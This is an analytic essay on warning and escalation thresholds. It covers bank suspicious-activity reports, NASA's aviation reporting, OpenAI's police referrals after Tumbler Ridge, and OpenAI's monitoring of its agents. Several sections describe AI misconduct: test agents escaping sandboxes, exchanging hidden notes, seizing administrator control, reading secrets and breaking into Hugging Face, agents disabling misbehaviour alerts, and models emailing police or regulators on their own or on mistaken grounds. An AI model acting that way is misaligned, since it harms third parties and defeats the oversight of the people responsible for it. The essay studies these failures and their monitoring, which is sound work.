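Another proposal from the same month could work against it. FinCEN wants a formal whistleblower programme, and the failures that bank employees could reveal include not filing required reports, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN's April 1, 2026 NPRM (Notice of Proposed Rulemaking)* (2026). There are good reasons to protect whistleblowers, who now risk their careers for very little. But if they double the chance of discovery and the fines stay the same, the bank's private threshold for reporting halves, and it will report more customers on weaker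 grounds.

### Whether pilots could bury their own warnings

NASA mostly avoids FinCEN's problem, even though pilots, like banks, risk almost nothing by raising a false alarm and file reports to protect themselves. The reasons have more to do with what happens to a report than with who sends it.

A pilot who files only to get the waiver is still describing something that happened, such as a missed instruction or a wrong turn on a taxiway, so the selfish motive does not make the report less informative. Repeated reports are also useful in aviation, because if ten crews misread the same sign, the sign is probably confusing. NASA's analysts combine reports of the same event into one record. A bank that files to protect itself, however, is often reporting a customer about whom it knows nothing bad, and needless reports about different honest customers provide no useful information even when combined.

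NASA has also kept up with the reading. Two analysts look at each report within five working days and decide whether it needs more work. In 2023, NASA received 408 reports per working day. If each analyst spent five minutes on each report, the reading would take 68 hours a day, which is the work of about nine people. At the same rate, reading 4.6 million suspicious activity reports would take about 430 people working full time, which the American government could afford. Finding out whether a customer is a criminal is harder than reading the report. Somebody has to obtain records, question people and perhaps spend months on the case, whereas an airport can often check a confusing sign by sending someone to look at it.

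A false report about a taxiway also does little harm. A report about a bank customer is an accusation, and so is an AI company's report to the police about a user. OpenAI had to consider making such a report about the account of the person who later carried out the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Accusations need a higher threshold, or at least an easy way to check them before they do harm.

If the FAA heavily fined pilots for not reporting hazards they had noticed, aviation would have the same problem as banking. Pilots would protect themselves by reporting every bump and late radio call, and analysts would have to search through those reports to find the next confusing clearance. The present waiver avoids this because it rewards pilots for reporting a particular mistake and doesn't penalize those who have nothing to report.

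Even without such fines, aviation regulators can fail to act on what they know. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that since October 2021 airliners and helicopters had come within about a mile of each other near the airport there 15,214 times, including 85 times when they were dangerously close. The FAA had this information but left the helicopter route open. NASA's analysts had no authority to close it, because they can only alert the people in charge.

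## OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account: when an automated flag should reach the police

Like banks, companies that run chatbots have to decide when to report a customer to the authorities. Usually their only evidence is what the customer has typed. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user who had been writing about gun violence, but did not tell the police. According to the police, that user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. She shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. At least 25 others were wounded.

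The messages are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning was. OpenAI has confirmed the outline of what happened, but most of the detail about its internal debate comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and from lawsuits that have not come to trial.

### What OpenAI confirmed and what employees reportedly wanted

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI shut the account down but, based on what it could see at the time, "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She also used a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, despite having a system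 for catching banned users who return. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the disagreement among staff. Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed them, and some urged senior managers to call the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the newspaper that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

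A later Journal investigation suggests that OpenAI staff disagreed about more than this one account. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, staff from several departments met in the summer of 2025 to settle the criteria for referrals, using about ten cases. Investigators wanted to refer far more than the 15 to 30 users a year that OpenAI typically reported. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI also worried that police arriving unannounced would distress a young person and their family.

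A teenager in Texas had ChatGPT role-play the shooting of his teachers and classmates. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI did not report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. From what has come out, the evidence against him looks at least as alarming as the evidence against Van Rootselaar. If OpenAI should have reported her, it probably should have reported him too, but only her case led to lawsuits and a public apology.

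The worried employees did speak up, and there is no report that anyone punished them. As at Thiokol, the warning reached managers and stopped there. A reviewer could have called the police without permission, which would have taken moral courage. It is less clear that anyone had a duty to call, because De George's conditions for such a duty include evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and colleagues who had discussed the same messages disagreed about them.

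### Who took the decision

Seven lawsuits filed in April 2026 allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company overruled it. On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the new suits blame the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations and politics. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone below him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use that phrase for things they believe but do not know first-hand.

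OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. His account does not identify who made the decision. OpenAI's internal messages could settle the question if they are disclosed in the lawsuits.

British Columbia filed its own suit in September. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the privacy policy in force in June 2025 already allowed OpenAI to share users' data with the authorities to protect the public. OpenAI's promises to users therefore did not prevent it from referring the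 account to the police, though they did not require it to.

Lawyers in the case also say that OpenAI kept quiet because reporting one such user would have meant reporting thousands, according to *Canada kiện OpenAI vì không báo cáo dấu hiệu vụ thảm sát*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. OpenAI has not accepted this, but the reasoning would not be entirely cynical. Any threshold applies to everyone whose messages look equally worrying, and most of those people will never attack anybody.

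### Waiting for an imminent threat

OpenAI's standard required a threat to be both credible and imminent. Credibility is roughly the probability p in the warning-threshold formula. The formula has no term for imminence, which matters only if waiting will bring better evidence in time. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so even a perfect reading of her messages in June might not have shown an imminent attack.

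Banning the account was a reason for OpenAI to refer her to the police on weaker evidence, because the ban made OpenAI less likely to see any later warning signs. A company can reasonably wait for clearer signs while it is still watching an account, but OpenAI closed this one and missed her new one.

Police can also combine information that no single company has. Van Rootselaar had allegedly used the gaming platform Roblox to simulate a mass shooting in a shopping mall. A referral would have given the RCMP a chance to connect that simulation to her OpenAI account and stop her, but nobody knows whether they would have done either.

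O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it were discovered today. Experts had begun helping to refine the criteria "several months" before her letter, so some of the changes probably came before the shooting. If so, OpenAI might have caught the case by applying the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned. An institution that lowers its threshold should recheck the cases that fell just short of the old one.

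The process is otherwise much the same, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software flags an account, trained staff read the messages in context, and the few most serious cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI still notifies the police only of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

### What a referral does to the person referred

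In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Software flagged the message, a human reviewer judged the threat credible, and deputies arrested her at her home. She told them she used Claude like a diary, according to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), and reportedly denied intending an attack. She faces a felony charge. The account comes from the arrest report, and Anthropic has not confirmed the case, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

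The Florida law covers threats made in a way that lets another person view them. Most people would not expect a diary to meet that condition, but the court has to decide whether a message to a chatbot does.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic bracelet and forbidden to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

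A sentence about killing someone can mean something different when ChatGPT has just proposed the next scene of a crime story than when it has just urged the user to get help. A company that leaves out ChatGPT's replies makes it harder for the police to tell fiction from a plan.

Police in another Florida case also received only the user's side, but they had other evidence. A 25-year-old man had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. When officers checked on her, she had screenshots of many harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three felonies in August and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today. The referral uncovered a crime, but it is less clear whether it prevented a murder, because his lawyer said he owned no guns, as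 the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

The woman's screenshots were valuable because they did not come from the conversation that raised the alarm. Sometimes such evidence reaches the company first. Futurism's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* describes a lawsuit in which a San Francisco woman says she told OpenAI in November 2025 that her former boyfriend was harassing her. She alleges that OpenAI's systems had already flagged his account over "mass casualty weapons", and that the company had suspended it, then restored it after human review. He was arrested in January on charges that included communicating bomb threats. If her account is right, OpenAI had both a flag and an independent complaint about the same man.

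### How many people for each real attacker

Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the precision of these referrals, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning a serious attack, a base rate of 1 in 5 million. The software flags 80 of the 100. It also flags 1 in 10,000 of the other users, or about 50,000 people. Human reviewers then decide whom to refer.

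| Who is referred to the police | People planning an attack | Everyone else | Wrong referrals for each real attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the software flags | 80 | 50,000 | 625 |
| Those who pass a lenient review | 60 | 5,000 | 83 |
| Those who pass a strict review | 40 | 500 | 12.5 |

A lenient review finds 20 more attackers than a strict one, but it also sends the police to 4,500 more people who were not planning an attack, or 225 for each extra attacker. If the police can stop one in four of the attacks they hear about, the lenient review prevents five more attacks, with 900 wrong referrals for each. If each attack would have killed eight people, that is about 110 wrong referrals for every life saved.

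Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on what the police do. Many people would accept 110 short doorstep conversations to save a life, but far fewer would accept 110 people spending 54 days in jail. OpenAI chooses the threshold for a referral but doesn't control how the police respond. Their response may also vary by country, so the right threshold in one place could be wrong in another.

Some privacy is lost before any referral, because employees in this example read the messages of about 50,000 people whichever standard they apply. Users who know this may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people whom a calm reply might have helped. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI has cited privacy as a reason for not automatically referring users who talk about harming themselves.

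### Referrals after the shooting

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, a rate of over 800 a year. That is at least 27 times the 15 to 30 a year that the Journal reported for the earlier period. The comparison is rough, because the earlier figure comes from unnamed sources and the number of users may have changed. Still, an increase this large suggests that the threshold did fall.

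The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. As evidence, it linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer who denies guilt and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. Rijo notes that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. It also has not published a count of wrong referrals, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase consists of real threats.

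Other official figures are easy to mistake for these. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026, but governments made those requests to OpenAI. The page also lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. Such material is itself illegal, so a reviewer does not have to predict what the user will do next.

Before the shooting, OpenAI would have faced few consequences for missing an attacker unless somebody discovered that it had seen the messages. It now faces 38 lawsuits in American courts over Tumbler Ridge, including British Columbia's. People it wrongly refers to the police have not yet caused it comparable trouble. This imbalance lowers the level of risk at which a referral serves OpenAI's own interests, much as fines for missing money launderers led banks to over-report. Some lowering was probably overdue,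 and 200 referrals a quarter is only about two a day, spread over more than one country. The danger is that the number will keep growing because nobody penalizes the company for wrong referrals.

OpenAI has also announced responses that stop short of calling the police, including letting ChatGPT end a conversation in which someone keeps fixating on hurting another person. If the user was only writing a story, ending the chat does far less harm than a police visit, so the threshold for ending a chat can be much lower. The company has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of referrals by country.

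### Canada's response

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives in late February 2026. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said afterwards that the government would make changes itself if the company did not do so quickly (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold above which AI companies must alert the authorities. In April, Sam Altman wrote to Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities.

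Canada had no law requiring such reports when he apologised, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). A federal task force was reviewing the rules, and its first recommendations were expected by the summer. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI's voluntary commitments did "not go far enough".

A legal standard would stop each company from choosing its own threshold in private. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are the ones who profit from them. But a law that punished only missed attacks would encourage companies to refer anyone who wrote a violent story to the police. A better law would also protect a company that reviewed a case carefully, recorded its reasons and reasonably decided not to refer it.

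### When an AI model makes the report itself

At OpenAI, software flagged the account and people decided what to do. An AI model that can send e-mails could in principle alert the authorities itself. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, then its newest model, had done this in tests. The testers gave the model access to a company's files and e-mail, planted evidence of serious wrongdoing, and told it to act boldly on its values. It sometimes locked users out of systems, or e-mailed the police and the press. In one test it found signs that a drug company had falsified clinical trial results and wrote to the American drug regulator.

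Anthropic had not designed this behavior as a product feature, though headlines made it sound like one. An employee explained that it appeared only when testers gave the model unusual freedom and unusual instructions. The company still advised caution with such instructions, because a model can be wrong if it sees incomplete or misleading information. The fraud in the tests was invented, and anyone who planted similar documents in a real company might be able to get an innocent firm reported.

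Models have also made accusations on much weaker grounds. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an automated testing tool, and described experiments in which models found apparent misconduct at fictional companies. Some models tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models were following the pattern of a whistleblowing story more than weighing the harm. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Andon Labs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran a simulated vending-machine business. It wrongly concluded that the business had closed, then tried to report the continuing two-dollar daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

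These experiments show that models can make mistaken reports, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use, and newer models may judge better. Even a low error rate could be a problem when companies use AI on a large scale. If models handled 10 million tasks a day and wrongly saw a serious crime in 1 of every 100,000, they would make 100 false accusations a day. A human employee who considers reporting an employer has usually worked there for some time, can ask colleagues what a document means, and risks a career by being wrong. A model doesn't face that career risk, which deters some justified warnings but also discourages careless ones.

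The main counterargument is that a model may be the only witness to a serious crime, particularly if it does work that several employees used to share. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be right in principle. For now, it tells Claude to basically rule this out, because the model's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, similarly said that a model must not make itself an enforcer of laws or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example.

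Neither rule requires a model to help with a crime or keep quiet about it. Claude may object, refuse to continue, or use a reporting channel that an authorized person has opened to it. A company could therefore let its models send concerns to a compliance officer, who can check the documents and question the people involved before accusing anyone. This would catch many mistakes about sugar and two-dollar fees, but it would fail if the officer was taking part in the fraud.

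## Alerts before the Hugging Face break-in: monitoring AI agents at OpenAI

While the OpenAI employees who debated the Tumbler Ridge account had to judge a customer, other staff had to judge alerts about the company's own AI agents in the summer of 2026. These agents are models that work on a computer by themselves and take many steps towards a goal. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to break in. They were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and were looking for the answers.

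The agents were not supposed to have any route to the internet. An OpenAI team had noticed agents getting online about six weeks earlier, and staff had dealt with two alerts since then. Most of the public evidence comes from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

### From the first sighting to the shutdown

The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments where they could get software only from an internal store. In May, some agents that could not find the files they needed began leaving notes for one another in the store. By 26 May, agents had found a way through the store to the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and noticed unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or mention any attempt to stop the work.

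One team at OpenAI knew of the escapes in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents were still unaware that agents were exchanging messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI knew of the escapes in late May, which is less precise.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and to get into other systems. The responders do not seem to have discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether they could have stopped the run themselves or could only have recommended stopping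 it.

OpenAI does not give their reasons either. A hacking test is bound to set off security alarms, so they may have thought the alert had an innocent explanation, much as an exercise seemed to explain the Egyptian troops near the canal in 1973. People who work with such tools also see very few real attacks. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, mention one large organisation where only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

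The responders, however, had confirmed that this alert was real. They did not know how far the agents would go. Suppose a pause would have cost $50,000 in lost work, and an attack on another company would have done $5 million of extra harm. Pausing would then have been worthwhile if the chance of such an attack was above about 1 percent. Agents that had already turned a software store into a route through the network probably had a greater chance than that of getting further.

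OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The case for a pause on 27 June rests only on what the responders had found by then, so it does not depend on hindsight. But outsiders do not know how many similar alerts the same people had rightly let pass.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store and it failed. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and this time responders discovered that the agents had administrator control. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement without the flaw the agents had used. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC) agents were on the internet again.

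So the responders were able to stop the tests, and they then fixed a software fault. But some of the agents came from a model that had been in training while the notes and the internet route were available, and replacing the store could not remove what the model had learned. The leaders of the response might have been more cautious if they had known about the agents' messages, which other people at OpenAI had seen in May and again on 27 June.

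Another part of the company had already seen the same behaviour and reacted differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for very long periods. It was told to post a result only on the company's internal messaging system, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the result on a public website. Earlier models had given up instead of continuing to look for a way out. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and restored it only with new safeguards. That happened several weeks before 20 July, so some staff probably knew before the break-in that a persistent model would keep looking for ways out of its sandbox.

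Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI mentions no internal alert about the agents between 7 and 19 July, so its monitoring seems to have missed the break-in.

At 12:03 on 19 July, the security tool raised an alert about unusual requests connected with the store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

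### Why the run continued

OpenAI's report contains no evidence that anyone feared punishment for raising an alarm or stopping a test, but the company had little reason to include any, since state officials were already investigating. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, but their task was to assess the models' behavior, not the staff's. Fear may therefore have played a part, but there are no accounts of employees who urged managers to act and were overruled, as there are in the Tumbler Ridge case.

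The report's other explanations seem sufficient. OpenAI writes that agents can behave in new ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising the problem may take several specialist teams. For example, a security engineer might see a port scan while a researcher sees a model cheating on a test, and someone who saw both would have had more reason to worry.

OpenAI has also promised to define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must join a response, and who may pause an activity or approve its restart. This suggests that at least some of these points were unclear in June. The company was still building tools to let responders quickly stop a whole class of tests.

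Nobody was reading the agents' reasoning while the tests ran. OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that the developers don't intend, but according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the monitors were not active in these tests. The alerts came from general security tools and an outage.

If these explanations are right, removing every personal penalty would have changed little. As far as anyone has reported, the on-call staff gave their honest opinion that the run could continue. They needed a rule for handling real alerts whose meaning is uncertain.

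### A pause unless the flag is false

OpenAI announced such a rule on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When the monitoring system flags concerning activity, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The teams then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the flag is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

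This changes the default from June, when the run continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. Before both shuttle disasters, NASA's managers put the burden of proof on the engineers who saw a danger, whereas OpenAI's rule puts it on the people who want to continue. If "conclusively" means 99 percent sure, staff will pause whenever the chance of a real violation is above 1 percent. By the warning-threshold formula, that threshold is right if letting a real violation continue is 99 times as bad as a needless pause. This ratio seems reasonable for most runs, because staff can restart a paused run but cannot undo a break-in.

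The rule would also have changed the decision of 27 June, if that alert had received the highest priority. The responders concluded that the alert was true but that the run could continue anyway, which the rule does not allow. However, if responders can dismiss a flag as false because the hacking is part of an authorised hacking test, the run will continue as it did in June.

On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

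The rule probably also changes the incentives of the person on call. If they stop an expensive run on a hunch, they may have to explain the lost work to the researchers who were waiting for it. They have less to explain when the rule requires the pause, so a false alarm is less likely to be held against them. Declaring a flag false is now the riskier choice for them, since that decision will look bad if the agent turns out to have escaped.

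Neither period begins until the monitors have flagged the activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the monitors check training runs of the most advanced models at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. At that interval, up to an hour and a half could pass between an agent's first suspicious step and the pause, even if everyone meets the targets.

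Staff also need a way to stop the run, because a quick alert does not help much without one. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

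### The price of watching and of pausing

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running it, so a test that used to cost $100,000 to run would now cost about $120,000. The share varies a good deal between kinds of work. In August the company had not disclosed how much of its total computing it monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and a spokesperson said it would not pass the cost on to customers. If it monitored half of the computing it uses to run models, monitoring would add about 10 percent to that total.

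The monitored share has since grown. The August rule covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations when the model had tools and was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitoring covered every internal use in which models had tools.

OpenAI pays this cost even when there are no alarms. False alarms also take up researchers' time when staff pause a run needlessly. If ten false flags a month each stopped the same run for four hours, that run would lose 40 of about 720 hours, or almost 6 percent.

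The company has lost much more time than that to deliberate pauses. In the summer it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and put its largest planned run on hold. After the September escape it paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. These pauses are a poor guide to how much time false alarms waste, because the September one followed a real escape and the summer one gave staff time to strengthen safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company was also worried about the hacking ability of Astra, a model it had not yet released.

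The evidence about false alarms is mostly indirect. The monitor OpenAI built for its long-running model pauses a session until the user has looked at it, and the user can continue if the monitor was wrong. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which were evidently frequent enough to be a nuisance. Letting the user decide keeps each false alarm short, but the user is also the person who most wants the work finished, and so may dismiss a correct alert.

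### How often monitors are wrong

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with four layers. Simple detectors first look for suspicious patterns inside the model as it runs. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, an investigating agent reconstructs the case, and, for sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares it with network records before anyone is called. OpenAI sets the first layer to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms there. (Training runs of the most advanced models skip this layer and start with the reviewer.)

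As with NASA's reviewers in series, each layer stops some false alarms but can also discard a real warning. To find some of these misses, OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the first layer did not flag. If the reviewer found 20 real problems in that sample, the first layer would probably have missed about 400 in all. The sample does not reveal problems that the reviewer also misses.

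In March 2026 OpenAI reported on an earlier monitor for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor had examined tens of millions of agent sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. That is at most about one alert for every 10,000 sessions, few enough for people to read. The alert count does not show how many bad sessions went unflagged, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure this with confidence. As one check, it compared the alerts with what employees had reported. *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, includes the objection that this is a low bar, which is fair because employees can report only what they notice.

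Replaying old incidents is a better test, since something is already known to have gone wrong. OpenAI ran its current monitors on the recorded behaviour from July and found that they would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. The timing suggests that OpenAI counted from the night of 9 July, when agents broke out of the sandbox itself. They had already reached the internet by another route early on 8 July, more than three days before the break-in, and it is unclear whether the monitors would have caught that.

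A replay also tests safeguards against a failure their designers have already studied, and the next incident may look different from past ones. When OpenAI replayed incidents from its long-running model, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

Both error rates are easier to measure on a fixed set of examples. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting a folder or publishing a program, and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 safe and 83 dangerous enough to be blocked or to need a person's approval. An AI model then gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the guard stopped any action that scored at or above a threshold.

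With Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by stopping nearly every safe one. At a threshold of 10, it stopped 88 percent of the safe actions. Raising the threshold to 35 cut that to 26 percent, but the guard then let some dangerous actions through. Sonnet, a larger model, did only slightly better.

These rates would be much too pessimistic for ordinary work, in which most actions are plainly harmless. They also depend on one person's idea of what is dangerous. When Turan had an AI model label the same actions in three roles, it called 87 of them safe as a pragmatic reviewer and 45 as a cautious one. Some of the guard's false alarms were therefore disagreements about how much risk is acceptable.

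Monitors that read a model's reasoning also need that reasoning to reflect what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* tested this in 24 environments and found current models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Agents can also cause a monitor to fail by interfering with it. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that agents did this during two internal coding tasks at OpenAI and that the company had no satisfying explanation.

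Misalignment flags can be useful even when nobody knows which ones are correct. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks the number of flags over the course of training and uses it to help decide whether to continue a run. If the share of flagged sessions doubles while the false-alarm rate stays the same, something about the model has probably changed, even if most of the flags are false.

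### When the reviewer gets tired

If a guard cannot tell safe actions from dangerous ones, the obvious solution is to send everything to a person. Turan used a simulation to show how this could make matters worse. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, n, reaches a capacity C. After that,

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)

with a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review, and only one in five from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to the 125 actions and varied the share that the guard sent for review:

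| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the middle row, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions get through if the guard sends every action for review. If the guard lets the 36 percent of actions with the lowest scores go ahead unread, about 35 dangerous actions get through, because the reviewer is fresher for the rest.

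Suppose the reviewer is past capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action has not yet fallen to its minimum, and 20 dangerous actions are still to come. One more review lowers the chance of catching each of them by two percentage points, which adds an average of 0.4 missed dangerous actions. If the extra action has only a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, reviewing it prevents an average of at most 0.1, so the guard should let it through.

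An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, if a guard sends 88 percent of harmless actions for review, the attacker has a 40 percent chance of success after 50 harmless actions. If the guard sends only 26 percent, the chance stays at zero until there are about 100 harmless actions.

These results come from a simulation. Turan assumed, rather than measured, how quickly the reviewer tires, and presents the result as a reason to run a study with human reviewers. The simulated reviewer never takes a break, and two thirds of the actions are dangerous, whereas a real reviewer might see one dangerous action in thousands. The general idea is plausible because hospital staff and guards have ignored real alarms after many false ones, although the student security analysts mainly became slower. But the simulation is not enough to recommend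 64 percent as a setting.

The table also suggests that increasing the reviewer's capacity is an alternative to sending fewer actions for review. Doubling it from 25 to 50 cuts the share of dangerous actions that get through from 57 to 39 percent, even if the reviewer still sees every action. That is slightly better than keeping the capacity at 25 and sending the best share of actions for review. A company might achieve something similar with shorter shifts or more reviewers.

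Under OpenAI's rule, a tired responder may wrongly decide within the 30 minutes that a flag is false, and the run then continues. Paging three teams at once makes this less likely if each team looks at the evidence instead of accepting the first answer.

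## Design rules for reporting and escalation systems

OpenAI requires staff to pause an agent unless they can show that a flag is false. This rule applies only after a warning has arrived, so it doesn't help when people keep a warning to themselves or a manager rejects it instead of passing it up. Several other rules could help in those cases, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

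### Stating the probability

In a modern version of the fable, the boy cries that there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf. The villagers come, find no wolf and decide that he is an alarmist. By the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. Two false alarms were a poor reason to ignore him, because even a perfect forecaster who gives two 5 percent warnings has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no wolf either time. But the villagers had no particular reason to trust a boy's estimate, or to know that a 5 percent chance was high enough to justify coming. He might have done better to give them the number and then tell them to come anyway, because a wolf would do so much damage.

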